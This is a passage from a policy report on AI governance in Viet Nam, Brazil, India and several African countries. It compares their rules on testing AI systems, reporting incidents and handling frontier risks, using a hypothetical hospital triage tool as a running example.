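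"Instrumental" means that the plan presents AI as a development tool that needs managing. Ethiopia's row conflicts with the study's discussion, which groups the country with Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Zambia as focused much more heavily on adoption and economic opportunity. The plans of those three were rated "low" for safety, while Ethiopia's got the same rating as Kenya's. The description fits Ethiopia's public statements, but the study includes no statements from Senegal. The grouping therefore seems to draw on both plans and public statements without specifying which applies to which country.

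Nigeria's standing also differs between the paper's discussion and its ratings table. In the discussion, Iluobe and Selvan place Nigeria in an intermediate position, behind South Africa, Kenya and Morocco, but in the table only Morocco matches it.

To deal with such disagreements, studies of this kind usually have two people rate the same documents separately and then report how often they agreed. Iluobe and Selvan mention no second rater and give no rate of agreement. They also do not explain where "medium" ends and "medium-high" begins, so another researcher could not easily check whether Kenya and South Africa belong in different categories. Their introduction refers to 12 national strategies, but their method and table have 13.

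The paper's rating for institutional detail hardly distinguishes between the plans. Twelve of the 13 countries got "substantive", and Mauritania got "moderate". South Africa got "substantive" even though its 2026 draft has only two sentences on a safety institute. The paper does not specify whether the rating is for that draft, which the government had withdrawn by the time the paper's collection closed, or for the 2024 framework.

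The sample of statements is also small, with 35 texts from ten countries and the African Union, or about three each. It excludes some material because of language and translation problems, and it covers only occasions on which AI was the main subject. A minister opening a data centre will talk about investment, so a low rating for safety may reflect the occasion as much as the government's priorities.

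Despite these weaknesses, the main contrast is probably sound. A second coder might rate Kenya or Ghana one step higher or lower, but seems unlikely to raise six plans from "low" on safety to the "high" they all received on development.

### Where the 26.8% comes from

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which compared 138 countries in 19 areas. Africa had the lowest average score of any region in the area called "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". The Global Center on AI Governance produced the index, and several of the paper's authors work there, so the paper does not independently confirm the index.

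A country counted among the 11 if the researchers found evidence of at least one of government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state actors. A university project or a charity's campaign could therefore put a country on the list even if its government had done nothing, so the share of African governments with safety activity may be lower than 26.8%. The researchers found no evidence of any kind in the other 30 countries.

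Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three categories. But the government framework that Segun and colleagues cite for it, the Kenya Digital Masterplan, only points to the need for a future national AI plan that would ensure safe systems and calls for more research on reliability. The masterplan assigned no one to do any testing. It rates as a mention on the four-level scale because it left the work of ensuring safety to a plan that did not yet exist.

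The denominator excludes 14 of the African Union's 55 members. The share for the whole continent would be 20% if none of the 14 had any safety activity and 45% if all of them did. The true figure is probably closer to 20%, because countries that are hard to survey tend to have fewer institutions of this kind, but the index data can't confirm this.

The evidence is also much older than the paper. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), Open Data Kosovo's notice of the first edition, researchers collected the data between 1 November 2021 and 1 November 2023. They finished as the Bletchley summit was drawing wide attention to AI safety institutes. The count therefore leaves out the African Union's 2024 strategy, Kenya's 2025 strategy and South Africa's 2024 framework. Segun and colleagues acknowledge the omission of South Africa's framework in a footnote. They use the figure to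 argue for an African AI safety institute, but anyone who quotes it now should date it to 2023.

The second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, with evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's press release on the results, does not update the 26.8% figure. It reports that the average number of responsible-AI topics in national frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in what the Center calls the Global South. The Center also names safety and security among the fastest-growing areas of AI governance. More than 11 African countries would probably qualify today, though much of the growth has been in non-binding documents. These made up 78% of the frameworks recorded in the Global South, compared with 42% in the Global North.

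Egypt's standing depends heavily on the measure used. It came second in Africa in the new index, behind Nigeria and ahead of Kenya, yet Iluobe and Selvan rated its plan "low" for safety. Both results can be right because the index also covers labour, inclusion, sustainability and the use of AI in public services. A country can do well on those while writing little about what happens when a model fails.

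### Missing evidence and unused provisions

All four studies depend on what researchers could find and read. If Viet Nam's cybersecurity staff had investigated a fraud carried out with cloned voices and sent the banks a confidential warning, it would not count on Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's incident-reporting indicator, which requires a published record. That rule is reasonable, since outsiders could not otherwise check the claim, but it would be wrong to summarize the resulting "no" as "Viet Nam does not handle AI incidents."

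Errors of this kind make countries look less prepared than they are. Counting the text of a plan can have the opposite effect, because a ministry gets credit for a promise it may never keep. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that strategies tend to promise more than governments can soon carry out. A government that publishes a polished plan and does nothing will look better than one that tests the software it buys without publicizing it. The two errors do not predictably cancel out.

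For the second edition of the index, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. In Africa, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, governments had carried out about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but only about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. The Center's release gives no separate African rate for safety.

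The Center interprets even "implementation" broadly. It accepts budgets, programmes and consultations, as well as institutions and monitoring systems, as signs that a government is putting a commitment into practice. A ministry could therefore count as having begun to implement its framework after holding one public consultation on chatbot safety, even if it had not tested a chatbot.

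## Model evaluation: what the plans ask to be tested, by whom and when

People can check a government's promise to test AI only if the plan specifies what triggers a test, what is tested, who tests it, what counts as a pass and what happens after a fail. For example, a public hospital might want software to sort arriving patients by urgency. A nurse types in the symptoms, and the tool returns "now", "within the hour" or "can wait". A local company sells the tool under its own name, but built it by adding instructions and a link to the patient records to a foreign developer's language model.

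### The parts of a testing rule

A complete rule for this purchase might read like this invented one:

> Before a public hospital uses software to rank patients by urgency, a laboratory accredited by the health ministry must test the finished product on 2,000 past cases from the country's hospitals, including at least 300 emergencies. If the software rates any emergency as able to wait, the hospital may not use it until the supplier corrects the fault and the laboratory repeats the test.

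A public hospital's use of the software triggers the test. Without a trigger, the company, the hospital and the ministry can each assume that the rule is meant for someone else. A law can use a risk class as the trigger instead, which may cover products the drafters did not foresee. But if the company selling the product assigns the class, it saves money by choosing a lower one. A government can also tie the test to public purchases. Auditors can check this easily because every purchase leaves a contract, but the rule then doesn't cover private clinics or the free chatbots that doctors use on their phones.

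The invented rule also requires the finished product to be tested. If it required only "AI" to be tested, the company could submit the foreign developer's published scores on medical exam questions and leave its own instructions untested, though the fault might be there. But even a test of the finished product can go out of date. If the developer replaces the model in June, the laboratory's March report will describe a version no longer in use.

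If a rule doesn't specify who tests a product, the supplier will probably do it, because it has the product and wants the sale. Suppliers know their products best, and even a small company can afford to test its own, but they get paid only if the product passes. An outside laboratory has less reason to be lenient, though the supplier may be paying it, and some countries may have no laboratory that can do the work. A ministry that can hire its own testers avoids both problems.

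The test uses 300 emergencies because a tool that misses one in 100 has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through that many without a miss. With 30 emergencies, the same tool would pass about 74% of the time. A law that requires only "adequate testing" allows either number. The invented rule also needs a limit on how many minor cases the tool may rate as urgent, because otherwise a tool that answers "now" for every patient would pass.

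If the rule sets no consequence for a failed test, the hospital can file a bad report and still switch the tool on. Someone needs the power to block the tool's use and to decide later whether the supplier has fixed the fault.

### Viet Nam's list of high-risk systems

Viet Nam's AI law specifies most of these details. The National Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the English text on the government's news portal, requires a provider to classify its system as high, medium or low risk before anyone uses it. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, rights or security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The rest are low-risk. Providers must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of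 a medium or high rating. If inspectors find a dishonest declaration, the authorities can order a new classification or suspend the system.

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets written requirements. The provider must manage risks, maintain data quality, keep technical files and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene, inform users and deal with incidents. None of these requirements sets an error rate or a minimum number of test cases. The assessment must also follow any existing technical standards for AI systems, so a standard for medical software could set those figures. Without such a standard, the assessment is closer to an audit than to a model evaluation.

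In Vietnam, a registered or recognised outside body must assess some high-risk systems, while providers of the others may assess their own or hire such a body. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets the route for each of 46 systems, and only six need outside certification. These six include software that cuts off benefits under ethnic-minority programmes on suspicion of fraud before anyone has checked, and robots that treat patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment. Banks may assess their own software for approving large loans automatically, and makers of self-driving vehicles may assess their own systems.

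Transport accounts for 31 of the list's 46 entries, and health care for two. Of the transport entries, 25 concern aviation, including the software that assigns boarding gates. Self-assessment under the AI law is less alarming in aviation than it sounds, because aviation also has its own safety regulators. A bank's lending software may not get a second check of that kind.

Once the grace periods end, a listed system may not enter service without a satisfactory assessment. The list took effect on 15 August 2026. Systems already in use by then have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are in health care, education or finance. A company that launches a listed system within six months of the August date also has until 1 March. No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to expect a public record of refusals. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in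 AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's review of the detailed rules, noted that companies were still waiting for guidance on how to carry out the assessments. The online portal for notifying the ministry had not opened either.

### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil has no such duty in force. The Senate approved a general AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill sorts systems by level of risk, based on an assessment of each tool's impact on human life and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each level.

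The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the Chamber was still drafting its own text and wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the elections. On 1 October the deputies were still discussing the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate.

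The bill's main tool for evaluation is the algorithmic impact assessment in Article 26, in which an organisation writes down whom a system could harm, how badly, and what it will do about it. An assessment is broader than a test because it can cover privacy and discrimination as well as wrong answers. It can also be weaker, because an organisation can complete one without running the software. How well the bill protects the hospital's patients depends largely on whether the final article requires test results to support the assessment.

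Who would check the work is also disputed. Slides on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados call for changes to the bill to protect the independence of the agencies that regulate each sector. The provisions they list for revision include Article 26 and Article 34, which covers accreditation and certification. They also argue that the data protection authority's expertise is in personal data and that most AI applications do not involve such data. By that argument, the health regulator would be better placed to check a triage tool, because it knows more about how to recognise a missed emergency.

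The high-risk classification that triggers an assessment has also drawn lobbying. A Brazilian Senate rapporteur's report describes three amendments that would have kept systems used by internet applications out of the high-risk class. This exclusion would save a company more work than any softening of the assessment, because a system outside the class does not have to be assessed.

The Senate's version also includes duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which extends it beyond finished products and towards foreign developers. Those developers can't yet plan for a Brazilian test, because the Chamber could change or drop the duties. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, warned companies that the whole text might change before final approval.

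### Voluntary testing in India and ASEAN

India's drafting committee decided against a separate AI law for now. According to the Press Information Bureau's account of its guidelines, the committee chose "not to regulate the underlying technology itself" and left AI applications to each sector's regulators. Companies are to test and disclose voluntarily, through industry codes, technical standards or self-certification. The committee wants extra safeguards, where needed, for high-risk uses in sensitive sectors such as health and finance, and expects some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures. But it advises regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions" and similar burdens unless they are necessary.

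The committee tried to give companies reasons to cooperate. A firm that adopts safeguards could get a government rating or endorsement, technical help, or access to a regulatory sandbox, where it tries out a product under supervision with some legal protection. Firms would publish the results of red teaming, and competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees would watch for broken promises. This could work for a large company with a reputation to protect. A small supplier that sells triage software to a dozen district hospitals has less to fear from bad publicity, and its competitors may not be testing either.

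The guidelines say that India's AI Safety Institute should test and evaluate AI systems for risks, and draft standards, metrics and testing frameworks with the sector regulators. The committee also recommended better access to computing power and to evaluation datasets that represent Indian conditions. Developers need such datasets to measure whether a system treats Indians fairly. The guidelines do not specify which systems the institute must test or by when, and they do not require organisations such as hospitals to contact it.

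Existing law covers part of the gap, but the committee gives a medical example that it may not cover. An Indian act bans using prenatal scans to determine a foetus's sex, because some parents would abort girls. Someone could misuse a radiology AI model for this purpose, so the committee wants the government to review the act. A developer that tested such a model only for its accuracy in finding tumours would miss this risk.

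Indonesia, Malaysia and Viet Nam can also draw on the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in 2024 and followed with a companion on generative AI in 2025. The 2024 guide advises organisations to test AI rigorously before deploying it, so that it works reliably across different situations. The guide is voluntary and sets no pass mark or penalty.

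### The three countries compared

The table compares Viet Nam, Brazil and India. It does not cover the other seven core countries: Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.

| Part of the rule | Viet Nam: law, decree and list | Brazil: bill | India: guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A place on the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems | Risk class ("níveis de risco", levels of risk) | None fixed; health and finance "may require additional safeguards" |
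| What is tested | The finished system; classification "does not apply to artificial intelligence models" on their own | AI systems, with separate duties for general-purpose models in the Senate's text | "the applications of AI" |
| Who tests | The provider ("self-assessment of conformity") or, for six systems, an outside body | Open while the Chamber drafts | Companies, voluntarily; the safety institute "should test and evaluate AI systems for risks" |
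| Standard for passing | The provider's legal duties, plus technical standards where they exist | Open while the Chamber drafts | None yet; the institute is to draft "evaluation metrics and testing frameworks" |
| After a failure | The system may not enter service, because the assessment is "a prerequisite" | Open while the Chamber drafts | Nothing automatic; existing laws apply if the system breaks them |
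| Level | Legal duty | No duty until the bill becomes law | Commitment with a named body |

Viet Nam ranks well above the other two countries on this scale. It is also the only one where a company can look up whether its product needs an assessment, although the standard for passing gives little detail.

### Why the rules stop at the application

*How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column by Nam Dương in the newspaper *Lao Dong*, sets out the relevant article of the decree that implements Vietnam's AI law. Under it, providers classify systems, and a model counts only as a component of a specific system. India reaches much the same position by leaving applications to sector regulators.

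There is a good argument for this, since the same language model can draft a hospital's parking notices and rank its emergency patients, but only errors in the second task can kill someone. A health regulator knows which delays are dangerous but has no particular expertise in general-purpose models.

The other reasons have more to do with which companies regulators can reach. Under Viet Nam's law, the provider is whoever puts a system into use under its own name, even if someone else built it. For the triage tool, that is the local company, which has an office that an inspector can visit. The law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country, and those whose systems need outside certification must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. But a foreign developer that only supplies the model behind another company's product is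 not its provider.

Limited access to information is a further obstacle. Tilleke & Gibbins explains that the Vietnamese decree requires providers to disclose only information they can lawfully obtain and control. They generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. This is fair to a local company that doesn't have the foreign developer's parameters and could not get them by asking, but the file the ministry receives may contain little information about the foreign model underlying the product.

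When a laboratory runs 2,000 cases through a triage tool, it also tests the underlying model, but only on triage. If 50 Vietnamese companies build on the same model, each may test its own product while a weakness common to all 50 goes unexamined. For instance, a tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests could affect triage, tutoring and legal advice. None of the 50 tests would cover the model's ability to write hacking tools, because none of the products is meant for that.

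The foreign developer may well have tested for both, but a local regulator would have to rely on the developer's own account of the results, and the portability gap would remain.

### The hospital's purchase

If public hospitals in Viet Nam, Brazil and India each bought the triage tool this month, the AI texts alone would call for very little testing. Medical-device rules may also apply in all three countries and could require tests of their own.

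In Viet Nam, the local company classifies the triage tool. Under the decree, a system is high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list, and both health entries on that list concern robots used in surgery or treatment. The triage tool is not listed, so it needs no conformity assessment by the company or anyone else. Yet it seems to fit the law's definition of high risk, which includes significant harm to life and health, because it could send a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue.

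If a nurse operates the tool and knows it is AI, the company can probably classify it as low-risk and file nothing. If patients type their symptoms into a screen and might think a nurse is replying, the tool is more likely to be medium-risk. The company must then prepare a file, notify the ministry and make sure patients know they are dealing with AI. The authorities may inspect a sample of such systems or rely on an independent assessment, but no one has to test the tool before patients use it.

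Two other articles in VGP's text could help. One calls for stricter risk management in health care, including reliability in real conditions of use, and requires ministries to write detailed rules for their own sectors. The health ministry could therefore require the kind of test in the invented rule. The other requires public agencies to publish an impact assessment for any system that significantly affects rights or the public interest, even if it is not high-risk. A public hospital might have to write one that identifies the risks and explains how staff can intervene, but it could do that without testing the tool.

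The low rating also affects who pays for mistakes. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must compensate people the system harms, even if everyone followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. That would give a hospital a strong reason to test a system before buying it. The rule does not cover a triage tool outside the high-risk class, so the hospital's liability for that tool depends on other law.

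In Brazil, the bill requires nothing of the hospital until it becomes law. If the Chamber keeps the Senate's approach, a tool that decides how long an emergency patient waits would probably be classed as high-risk, since the effect on human life is a factor in the classification. It would then need an impact assessment, and the foreign developer might also have duties. Whether anyone would have to run cases through the tool depends on the final text. A separate bill on AI governance in the public sector, number 846 of 2026, could also affect a public hospital. Senado Notícias lists it among the proposals pending in the Chamber.

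The guidelines do not require the tool to be tested before the Indian hospital buys it. The hospital may ask the supplier for test results, but the supplier may decline. The health authorities could issue a binding rule, or the safety institute could offer to examine the tool. Until then, the hospital's purchasing staff have to judge it themselves. According to the Press Information Bureau, the committee acknowledged in the guidelines that public officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, and recommended training them.

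Suppose the foreign developer updates its model in June, and the tool starts to rate women with chest pain as able to wait. The person most likely to notice is a nurse who sees the wrong patients waiting. In Viet Nam, the company must review the tool's classification if a change significantly alters the risk, but the tool would still not be on the list. The Indian guidelines encourage regular monitoring and testing in critical sectors but do not require it, and Brazil's bill may still be in Congress.

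## Incident reporting: who must report a failure, to whom, and what happens next

A nurse who sees a triage tool sending women with chest pain to the back of the queue can warn the doctor on duty, but that helps only the women in her waiting room. Other hospitals will keep using the tool until someone tells them, and the supplier may not find the fault for months. A working incident reporting system would send her warning to a body that can check it, alert the other buyers and make the supplier fix the product. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found relatively stable arrangements for this in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed.

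### From a nurse's warning to a safer product

The nurse first needs to know whether her case counts as an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries. It covers direct and indirect harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment.

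If a woman's heart attack went untreated for two hours because of the tool, the nurse has an incident to report. If the nurse moved her up the queue in time, it was a near miss. The OECD uses the broader term "hazard" for any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A faulty update to the tool would be a hazard even before the first patient arrived. Near misses are worth recording because they often have the same causes as serious accidents and are usually more common. Staff may also discuss them more freely, since nobody got hurt.

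*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that public collections of incidents use other definitions. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, accepts alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository counts an event only if it becomes public, so the nurse's case would not qualify until, for example, a newspaper wrote about it.

A government has to decide who must report a failure, since the supplier understands the product but the hospital sees the patients. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends requiring certain organisations to report, letting everyone else in the industry report voluntarily, and making it easy for the public to report. A nurse could then report a failure even if her hospital preferred to keep quiet.

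Deadlines depend on the kind of failure. Agarwal and Nene (2025) explain in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that Indian telecom companies have six hours to report a security incident. That deadline makes sense for a breach that is still spreading. A pattern of errors in how an AI system ranks patients may take weeks to notice, so the reporting period should start when someone recognises the pattern, and a short first report should be enough.

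The OECD framework mainly specifies what an incident report should contain. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible fields from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal on product recalls. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the sources or added something essential. Only seven are mandatory. A nurse reporting a failure can't be expected to know how the developer trained the model, and a long compulsory form would discourage her from reporting.

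An investigator needs technical details about the system that failed. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) criticises the OECD framework for leaving out such details about a system's design, implementation and intended use. One solution is to use two forms. The person reporting the failure, such as a nurse, files a short form. The receiving body then requires the supplier to state on a second form which version of the model was running that day and what had changed since the previous version.

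The framework gives no guidance on preventing or correcting failures after a report, so each government has to work that out itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats follow-up as a separate design choice, alongside matters such as enforcement and the anonymity of reporters. In the nurse's case, the receiving body might classify the fault as serious and have a laboratory run the new version on past cases. If the laboratory confirmed the fault, the body would warn every hospital with the tool that day. The supplier would correct the fault by going back to the old version, and the laboratory would add more women with chest pain to its standard test to help prevent a repeat.

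### India's proposals

India has no AI law, but its India AI Governance Guidelines recommend a central database of AI incidents that could also query smaller databases. Sector regulators could run their own if they used the standard format. Companies, public bodies and individuals could submit reports, and organisations could do so in confidence without fear of penalties. The proposal falls just short of a commitment on the four-level scale because the section on incident reporting names no body to run the central database.

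The guidelines also define an incident in two ways. The main text follows the OECD and requires harm. The glossary requires only that a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm or violating legal rights". A nurse who corrected the queue before anyone was harmed would have an incident to report under the glossary but not under the main text. Whoever designs the reporting form will have to choose between the definitions, which will determine whether India collects reports of near misses.

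The timetable is also a problem. The committee wants evidence from the database to inform India's system for classifying AI risks, but it scheduled the classification for the short term and the working database for the medium term. The first version of the classification will therefore have to rely on other evidence, much of it probably from abroad.

In January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser endorsed the database in a white paper. *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), a news agency report on the paper, lists safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches among the events the database would record. Public bodies, private companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports. Individuals, whom the committee had invited to take part, are not listed among those who would submit them, so a patient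 might need a charity to report for her.

The most concrete work concerns critical infrastructure. Grover (2025), in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*, reported that the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of India's telecom department, had drafted a standard for recording AI failures. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a report would cover the AI application, the cause, the location, the sector and the severity of the harm. The centre planned to begin with telecoms and digital infrastructure, then extend the standard to other sectors. It wanted companies to learn from incidents without being punished for reporting them.

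The government made the result an official standard in a notice dated 17 April 2026, which The Gazette of India (2026) published a week later. The standard sets out the structure and categories of an incident database. The notice does not require anyone to file a report, and it gives no deadline or address for reports. India is also promoting this approach abroad. In June it proposed changes to a similar draft for cable networks at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, according to the agency's meeting documents (ITU, 2026).

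Raju and Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, go further than the government. Ravindran also sat on the official sub-committee whose draft report preceded the guidelines. The two propose a federated database, in which a national database is linked to others run by sectors or regions. An independent ombudsman would oversee and audit it, check reports and set deadlines for each stage. Suppliers and users of high-risk public AI systems would have to report incidents, and software would collect further cases from news and court documents. A public register would list the AI systems the government uses.

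The proposal calls for an independent ombudsman but places the board that would manage incidents under the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that also pays for computing power and promotes the use of AI. An ombudsman there could face an awkward decision about whether to publish a failure in a product the mission had supported.

They also disagree with the committee about penalties. Under their proposal, sector regulators could fine those responsible for an incident or take the system out of use. A supplier that expects a fine for every fault has reason to hide them, but the committee's voluntary approach lets it say nothing. For telecoms, Agarwal and Nene suggest a compromise in which companies would have to report high-risk failures or face penalties, but would get some protection from liability if they reported in good faith. That seems the better design, because companies would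 risk more by staying silent than by reporting honestly.

India appears to have had no national database running by early December 2026. The one described in the white paper was still only planned in January, the April notice settled only a format, and no launch is known since, although officials may be testing something internally. New rules could still make reporting compulsory. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a safety-focused consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The consultation paper was overdue by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

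### Viet Nam, Brazil and the other plans

Viet Nam's AI law already requires developers and providers to act quickly to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, and to notify the authorities, who can order a suspension or a new assessment. Organisations and people that use the system must record and report the incident and help to fix the problem. These duties do not seem to be confined to high-risk systems, so they should cover a triage tool that needed no conformity assessment before hospitals bought it. The nurse's hospital would then have to report a serious incident, but a near miss that she caught herself might not be serious enough to count.

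In Brazil, the Senate's version of the AI bill would require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, including risks to life, disruption of critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. The authorities would set the reporting deadline and could order measures to limit the damage. The bill uses the term "incidente de segurança", which can mean either a safety or a security incident. The reference to risks to life suggests that the senators meant more than hacking, but the term leaves room for dispute. The Chamber of Deputies has not finished considering the bill, so these requirements are not yet binding.

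South Africa's withdrawn draft proposed an ombudsperson and a compensation fund. These could help people who know that an AI system has harmed them, but would do little to collect reports of near misses or to warn one hospital about a fault found in another's system. ASEAN's voluntary 2025 guide on generative AI does discuss incident reporting. The comparison does not cover the national plans of Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico and Nigeria.

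### What cyber teams and data protection authorities would miss

Many governments already have an emergency team for cyberattacks and an authority for data protection. Both have staff, reporting forms and some legal powers, so governments may want them to handle AI incidents as well.

Suppose a woman in Bihar who is eight months pregnant tells a health chatbot, in Bhojpuri, that she has a bad headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure. The chatbot misunderstands her and recommends rest. Nobody has broken into the system, the service has stayed online, and her data are safe.

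Agarwal and Nene examined the Indian rules that might apply to failures like this. The national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, defines a cyber security incident as a breach of security policy that results in harm such as unauthorised access or denial of service. The data protection act requires a report only when someone's personal data have been compromised. The chatbot's advice fits neither description. CERT-In's rules also include a broader term, "cyber incident", whose definition includes threats to public safety, and a lawyer might stretch it to cover dangerous medical advice. But the events that organisations must report are scanning, intrusion and similar attacks, so a hospital would have little reason to think it had to report the advice.

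The paper's examples come from telecoms. AI can help a mobile network aim its radio signal at users. If engineers train the model on people along one diagonal path through a district and then test it on data from the same path, the model will seem to work well, but people elsewhere in the district may get a worse signal for years. There is no attacker or data leak, and because the network never fails completely, there may be no single event to report. Other examples are customer service systems that mishear callers and software that restores service in the wrong order after an outage.

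Other countries' breach rules have the same limit. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives organisations 72 hours to tell the data commissioner about a personal data breach, but an AI system's bad advice in Swahili does not count as one. A data protection authority can sometimes do more when software makes a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan, but it usually relies on that person to discover the problem and complain.

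McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises governments to begin by collecting reports of security incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, has watched companies avoid sharing their failures, because a written account of a harm can become evidence against them in court. Governments also find it politically easier to collect security data than data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. They could broaden the system once they had the staff.

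The advice is practical, and a small country with a good cyber team might reasonably take it, but the woman in Bihar would have to wait for the second stage. A government could shorten that wait by letting health workers report AI failures through whatever channel they already use for faulty medical devices or bad reactions to drugs. The staff who handle those reports may know little about language models, but they would recognise dangerous advice.

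### Few incidents or few reporters

Without national systems, researchers turn to the public databases, which give a poor picture of middle-income countries. Agarwal and Nene report that the data lean heavily towards North America and Europe, and that a small group of individuals and a few Western newspapers supply a disproportionate share of the reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases in news outlets chosen partly by web traffic. An incident that only a Hausa radio station in northern Nigeria covered would probably never enter it.

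Using several databases does not solve this. Raju and Ravindran note that the MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, displays incidents from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm an incident. None of the databases they surveyed can compel an organisation to report.

Totals of reported incidents can be misleading. Suppose two countries each have 50 million people who use AI, and AI harms one user in 10,000 each year, causing 5,000 harmful failures in each country. If 20% of these failures reach a public database in Country A but only 1% do in Country B, the database will list 1,000 failures from Country A and 50 from Country B. Suppose also that people in Country B who use AI in English are more likely to report failures than people who use it in other languages.

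| | Harmful failures | Share reported | Records in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Country B, in English | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Country B, in other languages | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 |
| Country B, total | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |

Country B looks 20 times safer than Country A, although people in both countries are equally likely to be harmed. English-language incidents make up 60% of Country B's records but only 20% of the harm, so an official who relied on the database would spend most of the money on the smaller problem. If a campaign doubled the reporting rate to 2%, the number of recorded incidents would rise to 100 even if harm stayed the same, and newspapers might wrongly report that AI had become twice as dangerous.

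Companies and their staff have many reasons not to report failures. Agarwal and Nene list fear of lawsuits, lost customers and supervisors' reactions, a lack of trained people, and the feeling that reporting won't change anything. A shared format, such as the OECD's, makes reports easier to compare, and governments could one day pool them across borders, but the format removes none of these obstacles.

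A ministry in Country B could estimate its reporting rate with a modest audit. Doctors would read a random sample of chatbot conversations, in all the main languages, until they had found 500 harmful answers, and a clerk would look for each one in the database. If the clerk found five, the reporting rate would be about 1%. With so few matches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the 50 records in the database would represent roughly 2,200 to 15,000 harmful failures. Even the lower figure is more than 40 times the number recorded.

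## Frontier risk: how the plans treat severe misuse and loss of control

Incident reports help a government learn from failures that a country can survive a few times. A cyberattack that shuts down the power grid, or an epidemic started with an AI model's help, could do severe damage the first time, so officials have to prepare before they have any reports. Two events in 2026 tested how well they had prepared. In April the US developer Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the US government used export controls to force two later Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks.

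### What the plans contain

A full frontier-risk provision would include an emergency plan for each kind of severe harm, such as chemical weapons, and a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which someone has to act. For example, a provision could require the cyber agency to warn every power company within 24 hours if a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

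The best evidence on Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa comes from Iluobe and Selvan, who found that the plans and public statements gave little attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. They write in their conclusion that existing plans seem to give structural risks no attention at all, but "little" is the safer reading because Kenya's strategy discusses the power of large platforms.

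The table shows the nearest provisions in five core countries and what each would do in a severe cyberattack. It does not cover Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia or Mexico.

| Country | Nearest provision | Use in a severe cyberattack | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | Companies must fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can order a suspension | Could stop a product on the Vietnamese market, but not an attacker's model abroad | Legal duty, for incidents in general |
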